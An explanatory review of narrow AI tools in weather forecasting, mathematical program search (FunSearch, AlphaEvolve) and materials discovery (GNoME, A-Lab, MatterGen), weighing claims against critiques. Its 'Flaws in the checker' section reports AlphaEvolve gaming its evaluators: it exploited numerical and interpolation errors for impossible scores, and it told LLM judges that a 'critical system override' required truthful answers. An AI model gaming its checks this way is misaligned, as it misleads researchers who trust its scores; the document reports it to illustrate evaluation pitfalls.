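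### Record-breaking extremes

An AI model learns from past weather, so it might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI models are indeed worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record heat, cold and wind, whereas other studies found them as good or better. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, looked for the cause of the disagreement. They tested three AI models and the high-resolution single run of the IFS on the same cases from 2022. A record meant a value beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. For heat, they found:

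| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| IFS, single run | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

The IFS missed fewer records but forecast about one and a half times as many as occurred. Studies that score only the cases in which a record did occur ignore these false alarms, and so favour the IFS. A forecaster could do well on such a measure by predicting a heatwave every day. Another common score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, and so favours the AI models. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, except for Pangu-Weather's, which were consistently the least informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study with an overlapping set of models, was more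 favourable to AI. After adjusting for such biases, it found GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, the most informative in most settings.

Single forecasts are a poor basis for this comparison. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 35 or 39 °C, and the record is 38 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict 37 °C, which is not a record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single physics-based run would show one of the two outcomes, so it would forecast a record about half the time. An ensemble can report the 50 per cent chance of a record.

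Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore compared ensembles, testing Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of its GenCast against the IFS ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Their main measure for records was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the IFS and GenCast 21 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

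Part of the gap comes from comparing the AI models with uncorrected physics-based forecasts. After a standard statistical correction, the IFS ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, though its probabilities were still less accurate.

The results also depend on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained about 796,000 record values for 2022. ERA5 contained 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, but by less. Between 50 and 52 per cent of station records were higher than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS. This is good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast record heat at least as well as physics-based ones, but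 it covers only temperature in a single year. It does not show whether they can do the same for unprecedented rain or tropical cyclones.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasts mainly predict a storm's track (where it goes) and its intensity (how strong its winds become). Large-scale air currents steer a hurricane, while its intensity depends on small-scale processes near the core. Forecasters long assumed they needed a very fine grid to predict intensity.

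The 2025 hurricane season was a demanding test for AI models because the forecasts had to be ready before the storms arrived. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the center's forecasters beat nearly every model on Atlantic tracks, but that Google DeepMind's ensemble average was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. At five days, the official forecast was off by an average of 300 km. TechSpot reports a preliminary comparison in which DeepMind's error was about the same, while that of the main US physics-based model was more than twice as large.

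DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30 per cent below the official forecast's at five days. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted Louisiana.

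The comparison with human forecasters is slightly imperfect, partly because they can see DeepMind's output before they issue their own forecast. They also avoid sudden changes, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. Lowry notes that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

Progress on intensity has been less even. In the first part of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases beat both. ECMWF's AI model was far worse, and in 2025 its intensity forecasts were less accurate than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction for the single-forecast version. In the cases described in ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, the correction cut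 the average error from about 70 knots to 23. All systems still underestimate the peaks of some storms that strengthen quickly.

A coarse grid does not seem to be the main obstacle. DeepMind's cyclone model uses data at 28 km, similar to AIFS, but its developers also trained it on expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company estimates that such a gain used to take a decade. It does not fully understand how the model does so well at this resolution. The storm records are probably part of the reason, and if so, a narrow tool's weakness can come from its training data and be reduced by better data.

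### What the AI models still need

The quality of an AI forecast is limited by the quality of the analysis it starts from, which physics-based systems still produce. These systems also produced the ERA5 training data, whose quality Magnusson lists as a limit on AIFS.

A fault that ECMWF staff nicknamed "rain pox" showed how closely AIFS depends on the IFS. Soon after AIFS went into operation, its maps began to show blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Pinnington traces them to an IFS upgrade that had changed the soil moisture values in the analysis. Rain makes soil wet, but the network had also learned to predict rain from wet soil, so the new values produced false showers. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained the network to give soil moisture less weight. When the IFS changed again in May 2026, the new version of AIFS lost some accuracy, most of all in the Arctic, according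 to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. The loss was smaller when ECMWF checked the forecasts against observations.

ECMWF is also trying to forecast without data assimilation. In its AI-Direct Observation Prediction project, a network learns from past observations to predict future ones. For example, it can estimate the wind in places without instruments because it has learned how satellite readings relate to wind elsewhere. Skipping assimilation could speed up warnings. The forecasts improved with successive versions in 2025, but Pinnington still describes greater accuracy than today's systems as a potential benefit. Even if the project succeeds, it will still need satellites, buoys and ground stations, which governments mostly pay for.

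None of this work required a general agent. Engineers built a tool for one step of the forecasting process. The other steps, including delivering forecasts to users, were already in place.

### Benefits to people

The evidence that AI forecasts have helped people is much weaker than the evidence that they are accurate. The best-known case is Hurricane Melissa, which reached Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. Four days before landfall, the official forecast predicted its track to within about 20 km, and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, ranks DeepMind's model first for this storm. Google's *Ask a Scientist* says the model gave the Jamaican authorities an extra day of warning, which let them make "life-saving emergency preparations".

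That is plausible, but Google gives no estimate of how many lives the extra day saved. An estimate would require knowing what forecasters would have predicted without the model, and what the authorities and residents would then have done differently. The forecasters had many other models, and a good forecast does not save people who cannot leave or have no shelter.

Randomised trials could show whether AI forecasts help some users, though not in the case of hurricane warnings, which would be unethical to withhold. Farmers who depend on the monsoon are better suited to a trial, because they must decide what to plant and when before they know when the rains will come. Researchers could send an AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival to randomly chosen villages, then compare planting, harvests and income with those in other villages. They would also need a group of villages that receives the best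 conventional forecast. Without it, the trial couldn't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of having any forecast, much of which may have been available before AI.

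## Machine-checked search: mathematics and algorithms

For many problems in mathematics and computing, a program can score a proposed answer in seconds or minutes, whereas checking a weather forecast means waiting days. An answer that passes an exact check is correct no matter what produced it. Narrow tools for these problems need neither a laboratory nor a large archive of measurements.

### Propose, score, repeat

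These tools all run a search loop that proposes candidates, scores them automatically and builds on the best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the task of drawing as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A computer can check any network of 50 points almost instantly, but there are more than $10^{368}$ possible networks.

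A traditional search adds or removes one line of a network at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score. It often gets stuck at a network that no single change improves. A language model can instead rewrite a program that draws the network, but this is slow, so the search may test thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. It can still do better because many of the best mathematical objects are highly regular, so a short program can describe them, while the messy networks where a traditional search gets stuck often have no short description.

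Google DeepMind built four of the best-known systems of this type:

| System | What it searches over | What makes the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Ways to multiply matrices | A neural network trained for this task |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Short sequences of processor instructions, such as those for sorting | A neural network trained for this task |
| FunSearch (2023) | One function of up to 10 or 20 lines of code | A small language model trained on code |
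| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Whole program files, up to hundreds of lines | General-purpose language models (Gemini) |

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev learned by trial and reward. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted some of AlphaDev's sorting routines. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) reports that DeepMind conceded it could not apply AlphaTensor beyond matrix multiplication.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

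In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features (number, shape, colour and shading), and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest one has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for cards with any number of features, $n$.

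With eight features there are 6,561 cards and about 7 million sets to avoid. One easy way to avoid them all is to use only two of the three values for every feature. Any three different cards then differ on some feature, where two of them share a value and the third does not, so they can't form a set. This gives a cap set of $2^8 = 256$ cards. Fawzi (2026), one of FunSearch's developers, recounts in the talk *FunSearch* that the largest cap set mathematicians had found had 496 cards, and that FunSearch found one with 512.

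The developers wrote a simple program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. Its output is always a valid cap set, and the score is the number of cards in it. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch typically needed millions of proposed functions per problem. Fawzi thinks the method worked well here partly because the problem is so structured, and adds that a person can learn more from a short program than from a list of cards.

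*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), the paper that introduced FunSearch, also examines how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension $n$. For large $n$, its size is roughly $c^n$ for some constant $c$. Mathematicians had shown that $c$ is at least 2.217 and at most about 2.75. FunSearch found a finite structure that raised the lower limit to 2.220, closing less than 1 per cent of the gap between the two limits.

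### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing, and it takes up much of the running time of AI models. The method taught in school uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4-by-4 matrices, or 64 in all.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. To multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, one can therefore cut each into four 2-by-2 blocks and use seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications.

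The same trick extends a 4-by-4 method to much larger matrices. If the method uses $r$ multiplications, then two matrices with $n = 4^k$ rows and columns take

$$r^k = n^{\log_4 r}$$

multiplications. The exponent is $\log_4 49 \approx 2.807$ for Strassen's method and $\log_4 48 \approx 2.792$ for a method with one multiplication fewer. For matrices with 1,024 rows ($k = 5$), this means about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, a saving of 10 per cent.

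AlphaTensor reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only in an arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. It was the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. They point out that some older methods also use fewer than 49 but do not work recursively. Those methods rely on $ab = ba$, which is generally false when $a$ and $b$ are matrices.

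AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by rewriting a standard optimisation program, supplied by the team, that searches for such methods. Over 15 successive changes, its language models added, among other things, random noise to help the search escape dead ends and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. The evaluator then rounded the results to exact values to rule out numerical error. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes this way.

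Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the 4-by-4 result has much practical value. Most applications use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. The new method would therefore need between 50 and 144 real multiplications on real matrices, depending on how many of its 48 multiplications involve complex numbers. If all 48 do, the method would need fewer real multiplications than Strassen's only for matrices with more than $10^{32}$ rows.

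The result did not advance the general theory either. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are useless in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

### Success rates and failures

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them, beat it in about 20 per cent, and fell short in the remaining 5 per cent or so. Many of the matched constructions may be impossible to improve. The team selected the problems, and outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of them and advised on how to state them. The percentages therefore reflect how AlphaEvolve does on problems that suit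 it, and are weak evidence of how it would do across mathematics as a whole.

Some of the improvements were tiny. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The proven upper limit is 868. It also lowered a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

Davis was unsure how much such results matter to mathematicians. The earlier record of 592 came from a theoretical study of symmetry, which seemed to Davis more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. Davis also objected that the team had described only the problems where it set a record, and asked it to publish the others, along with the human time, computing power and number of attempts each took.

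Georgiev and colleagues, who include Tao, largely met the first request five months later. They describe all 67 problems they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. They give no overall success rate, and one would mean little because they included solved problems as tests. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on several. For example, it placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had suspected this was possible but had failed to find such an arrangement in months of trying.

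AlphaEvolve did badly on other problems. One was to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stays between −2 and 2, whether one adds up every term, every second term, every third term and so on. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after the team suggested a type of pattern to try. In another test, the team hid that the problem was about prime numbers. AlphaEvolve identified a relevant function from number theory, but its bound of 0.938 fell short of the 0.993 that mathematicians had reached by elementary methods in the nineteenth century.

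The answer to Davis's question about effort is less complete. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one easy problem, a cheap language model beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars. AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem wrote its instructions.

Several records were soon beaten. In a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. Other results were useful mainly as a source of ideas. AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired two papers by Tao, and in one case a simpler construction made by hand was better than AlphaEvolve's.

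### Flaws in the checker

This kind of search maximises a score, so any gap between the score and the real aim can ruin the result. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the checker estimated an integral (the area under a curve) numerically. AlphaEvolve repeatedly produced wildly irregular functions that made the estimate wrong and so received impossibly high scores.

A second case concerned the smallest number of triangles that a network with a given number of connections can have. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the checker plotted each as a point and joined the points with straight lines. The aim was to make the area under the lines as small as possible. The true curve arches upwards between certain points, so a straight line there cuts off part of the area. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much as possible and scored better than the true optimum. The team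 replaced the straight lines with a bound it could prove, and the search then converged on the correct answer. The error was easy to notice because mathematicians already knew the answer, but on an open problem the same flaw could have passed for a new record.

The problem is worse when the checker is a language model. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by writing questions for three guards, played by cheap language models, to find out which door hid a prize. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, but the guards were too unreliable to answer the convoluted questions correctly. AlphaEvolve later got a perfect score by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth.

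### Gains in practical use

Davis found AlphaEvolve's practical results more impressive than its mathematics. The best documented is in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take on more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula, only a few lines long, that ranks the available machines for each new job so that less capacity is left unusable. Novikov and colleagues developed it in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across the company. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average.

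AlphaEvolve also sped up a key operation in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The optimisation took days instead of the usual months. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from a chip circuit too, but this was less valuable than it sounds because software used later in the design independently caught the same redundancy.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, reports that Google now regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips. AlphaEvolve has also reduced the amount of data that one of Google's main databases writes to storage by 20 per cent. The delivery company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent, saving over 15,000 km of travel a year. In power grid planning, AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found workable solutions to a standard problem from 14 per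 cent to over 88 per cent.

The update gives some evidence that AlphaEvolve can be useful in science outside mathematics, for which Davis saw "zero evidence" in June 2025. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. It also designed circuits for simulating molecules on a quantum computer, with a tenth of the error of earlier circuits. Both are improvements to scientific instruments or methods, which researchers still have to use to make discoveries. The update lists only successes, so it doesn't show how often companies and scientists try AlphaEvolve and get nothing useful.

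### Why constructions suit the method better than proofs

A single example can prove that something is possible. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 fit, and a computer can check it. Proving that 869 do not fit requires ruling out every possible arrangement, which an example cannot do.

A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is 2,112. A full solution requires both a tiling with that number and a proof that no smaller number will do. AlphaEvolve found the tiling, but Georgiev and colleagues say it cannot currently handle the proof, which is the harder part.

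Software can check a formal proof as strictly as it can check a tiling, but failed attempts at a proof are harder to score. An arrangement of 590 spheres is clearly closer to the record than one of 580, even though both fall short. Two incomplete proofs usually can't be compared this way, because the one with more finished steps may depend on an approach that cannot work. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements add up, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. Theories are even harder to score, because no program can calculate how useful a new definition will be to mathematicians in twenty years.

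Some proofs do depend on a construction, and the method can help with those. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many lines as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is believed to take impractically long for large networks, so computer scientists ask how close to the best a fast program is guaranteed to get. The standard way to prove a limit on this is to find a "gadget", a small network that translates a problem already known to be hard into this one. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem about networks of every size, while the rest of the proof stays the same.

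AlphaEvolve found a 19-point gadget that lowered the limit from 98.83 to 98.7 per cent of the best division. If the usual assumptions of the field hold, no fast program can guarantee more than that. AlphaEvolve also made the checking about 10,000 times faster, so it could search much larger gadgets. The team verified the final gadget again with the original, slow method.

Fawzi and a colleague are also using program search to find compact proofs of inequalities, and have preliminary results. As a simple illustration, one can prove that $x^2 - 2x + 3$ is never below 2 by rewriting it as $(x-1)^2 + 2$, because a square is never negative. They are looking for proofs of this type for much longer expressions.

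Mathematicians can also combine AlphaEvolve with systems that write proofs. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in geometry over finite number systems, Deep Think, another AI system, proved that the construction was correct, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that software could check. The last step failed for harder versions of the problem, so the mathematicians had to check those proofs by hand.

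The need for an automatic score also excludes most of the natural sciences. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since a computer can simulate or automate only some experiments. Even within mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at results already within reach that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

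### Whether AlphaEvolve is a narrow tool

Davis rejects Google DeepMind's claims that AlphaEvolve is a "coding agent" and that it is becoming "general-purpose". An agent acts on the world, Davis argues, and AlphaEvolve is no more an agent than a desk calculator. Davis also considers the range of problems it can address remarkably narrow, even within mathematics.

AlphaEvolve as a whole is a narrow tool, although its subjects range widely, from sphere packing to delivery routes. In all of them it performs the same task, rewriting a program to raise its score. A person chooses the problem, writes the evaluator and decides what to do with the result.

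AlphaEvolve's main component, Gemini, is a general-purpose model that can write essays and answer medical questions as well as change code. AlphaEvolve depends on that breadth more than its predecessor, FunSearch, which used small models trained only on code and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve gets better as its language models improve, and its results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small model in their matrix experiments.

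A ban on broad language models would rule out AlphaEvolve in its present form, but not machine-checked search as a whole, since AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and FunSearch all worked without such models. Cheaper models can also partly make up for being weaker by making more attempts. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues needed about twice as many calls to a cheap model as to an expensive one. The ratio tended to be larger on harder problems, and on one of them the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Fawzi's work on inequalities uses freely available language models that run on local computers.

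## Synthesis in the laboratory: new materials

A computer can fully check a mathematical construction but not a new material. It can estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable, but chemists must find out in the laboratory whether they can make it and whether it is useful.

Most of this work concerns inorganic crystals, solids such as salts, metal oxides and alloys whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on them. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that people have made, holds about 220,000 structures. Open databases of computed crystals, such as the Materials Project, add millions of hypothetical ones.

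### The convex hull

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other substances. To test this, researchers estimate the crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. They then compare it with the best alternative, the lowest-energy mixture of other substances that contains the same atoms:

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{best mixture}}$$

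In this example, energies are per atom, relative to the pure elements, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Two imaginary elements, A and B, form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −600. The four atoms in a proposed crystal, A₃B, could instead form two atoms of pure A, with energy 0, and one unit of AB, for an average of −300. If A₃B has an energy of −330, ΔE is −30 and the crystal is stable. If its energy is −280, ΔE is +20 and the atoms would release energy by separating into A and AB.

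On a graph of energy against composition, the lines that join the stable substances form the convex hull. A stable crystal lies on the hull, and an unstable one lies some number of meV per atom above it. The hull moves whenever someone finds a substance with an energy below it. Suppose another new crystal, A₂B, has an energy of −480 meV per atom. The atoms of A₃B could then form one atom of A and one unit of A₂B, with an average energy of −360, so A₃B would now be 30 meV per atom above the hull.

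Even a crystal on the hull may be impossible to make. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, point out that the hull generally describes perfect crystals at absolute zero. Chemists heat powders in a furnace, where a reaction may stop before reaching the lowest energy, or another compound may form first and use up the ingredients. For example, the oxides LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are almost equally far above the hull, but the ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ have a much stronger tendency to form something else. The hull can also be too strict. About half of the materials in the ICSD lie above it, and diamond, for example, is unstable but lasts.

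### GNoME's catalogue

Google DeepMind's GNoME searches for crystals that lie below the existing hull. It generated over a billion candidates, mainly by swapping elements in known crystals (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). A neural network predicts their energies, the team runs DFT on the most promising, and the results become training data for the next round. DFT confirmed fewer than 6 per cent of the network's selections as stable in the first round and more than 80 per cent after six rounds. These percentages measure agreement with another calculation, not how many of the crystals can be made in a laboratory.

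GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Experimenters had made 736 of these without GNoME's help. The matches show that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they reveal little about the other 99.8 per cent, most of which presumably nobody has tried to make.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether the predictions were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found that each corresponded to a known structure in the ICSD. Some other entries seemed chemically absurd, such as a compound with 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms. About 11 per cent of the catalogue contains highly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in minute quantities.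 The few possible uses the paper gave were as lithium conductors for batteries, and Cheetham and Seshadri expect many of these to break down at battery voltages.

Their main objection concerns disorder. Terbium and samarium are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. GNoME's catalogue lists TbSmSeO₂ with each metal in its own positions, which makes the structure look new. If the metals mix, the compound has the same structure as the long-known La₂SeO₂. The calculation finds the ordered version more stable because it ignores entropy, which favours random mixing at furnace temperatures.

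Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the underlying approach was sound because the overall compositions were believable, and they expected some of the 381,000 to be truly novel. DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all its claims and had deliberately combined known structures with different elements. That is a fair defence against part of the charge. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* that changing a known material's composition step by step has proved valuable for improving its performance. But the defence does not address disorder.

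A team led by Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth estimated how common the problem is (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, 2025). They trained a neural network on the ICSD to predict from a compound's composition whether different elements would share positions. It was right for 90 per cent of the compounds held back for testing. It classed 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's stable structures as probably disordered, compared with 39 to 47 per cent of the computed structures in the Materials Project.

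This is itself a prediction, and Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's compositions differ greatly from those the network learned from. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) uses a much more cautious method, which counts a structure only if a possible disordered parent is already in an experimental database. It puts the share in a GNoME sample at 0.73 per cent, but treats this as a lower bound because the databases are incomplete. A disordered crystal can still be useful, and the ordered version gives some idea of its properties. But its real properties may differ markedly from the predicted ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses those predictions to pick candidates.

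### A-Lab

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory, to make predicted crystals faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its three robot arms, which mix powders, load furnaces and take the products to an X-ray machine. Software then infers from the scattered X-rays which crystals have formed. The first recipes are based on those for similar compounds in a database of 33,343 published recipes. If a recipe yields too little of the target, an algorithm chooses new ingredients or temperatures.

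A calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, shows how this works. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C, all four gave the same two compounds, which had almost no tendency to react further. The algorithm therefore tried two other combinations of ingredients. One reacted by a different route and, at 1,000 °C, gave a product that was 75 per cent CaFe₂P₂O₉.

A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Chemistry World (2024) gives its pace as 21 experiments a day. At that rate, trying each of GNoME's 381,000 candidates once would take about 50 years.

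Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of its successes were probably known disordered compounds. In other cases, known compounds or mixtures of them explained the data better than the target did. Leeman and colleagues also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. An independent geometric comparison, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found close matches in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database for all 43 compounds A-Lab made, including two that needed human help.

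Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data supporting the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later published an *Author Correction*, which Dairaghi dates to January 2026 in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. After checking the data by hand, the team confirmed 36 of 40 successes and judged four inconclusive. It also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

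In the corrected result, A-Lab found working recipes for 36 of 57 targets, even if some of the products were already known or partly disordered. This is still an achievement in automation, but it is not evidence that the laboratory discovered any new materials.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, is a diffusion model, like AlphaFold3. It generates crystal structures to match a property the user requests, such as hardness. Its developers made one of the proposed crystals in the laboratory, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆). Its atoms were disordered, but the team presented the compound as new.

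According to Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, MatterGen's tantalum-chromium compound is essentially one that chemists first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The known compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and Juelsholt's analysis of the original X-ray data suggests that the new sample was closer to this than to the proposed one-to-two ratio. The known compound also resists compression slightly better (181 against 169 gigapascals), although MatterGen's developers had presented theirs as a superhard material.

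Juelsholt concludes that MatterGen cannot distinguish its predictions from its training data, so a person has to inspect each prediction. That is a broad conclusion from a study of one synthesised compound. The only known compounds Juelsholt found among MatterGen's other public predictions were some iron oxides, which are probably ordered versions of disordered ones. But the failure does seem systematic for disordered crystals, because an automatic comparison can treat the ordered version of a known crystal as a different structure.

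Generative models may also miss crystals that really are new. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a new type of structure in a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin through exploratory laboratory work. The structure stacks two known kinds of layer in a new way. They then gave MatterGen and another model, DiffCSP++, the formula of this compound or a close relative, and neither model produced the right structure in the attempts allowed. DFT put the gadolinium compound on the hull, so it could have been used to identify the compound as stable if a model had proposed it.

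### Predicting which crystals chemists can make

Several groups have trained neural networks to predict directly whether chemists can make a crystal. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four of them on 2,673 hypothetical oxides that a generative model had produced. For comparison, they calculated that only 16 per cent of the oxides resembled known materials in both lying less than 100 meV above the hull and having a recipe without strongly favoured by-products. Three of the networks predicted that chemists could make 50, 72 and 77 per cent of the oxides, while the fourth, SynthNN, predicted 14 per cent. Even for oxides more than 200 meV above the hull, the first three predicted that chemists could make between 39 and 66 per cent.

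Schlesinger and colleagues did not try to make any of the oxides, so the comparison shows that the networks' predictions conflict with thermodynamics, but not how often they are wrong. Still, it would be very surprising if chemists could make most of the highly unstable ones. A likely reason the networks overestimate which crystals can be made is that chemists rarely publish their failures, so the training data contain hardly any examples of crystals that would not form. Robotic laboratories could help because they record every failed attempt.

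### A direct test of 34 predictions

The best recent test of the databases is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* by Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026). They chose 34 three-element compounds on or very near the hull in three public databases and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. They counted a compound as a success only if it formed the predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before. Three of the 34 (9 per cent) succeeded. A fourth, whose composition was already known, formed a new structure, different from the predicted one.

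Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and 11 separated into several substances. The results give some support to Jakob and colleagues' network, which predicted that all six targets that formed a predicted structure, including two that turned out to be known already, were more likely to be ordered than disordered. But two targets with a predicted disorder risk of only 1 per cent separated into other substances.

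Di Gianluca and colleagues also discuss earlier tests, including those led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein:

| Test | Targets attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 new compounds with the predicted structure |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | None formed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 made, 6 of them already known |
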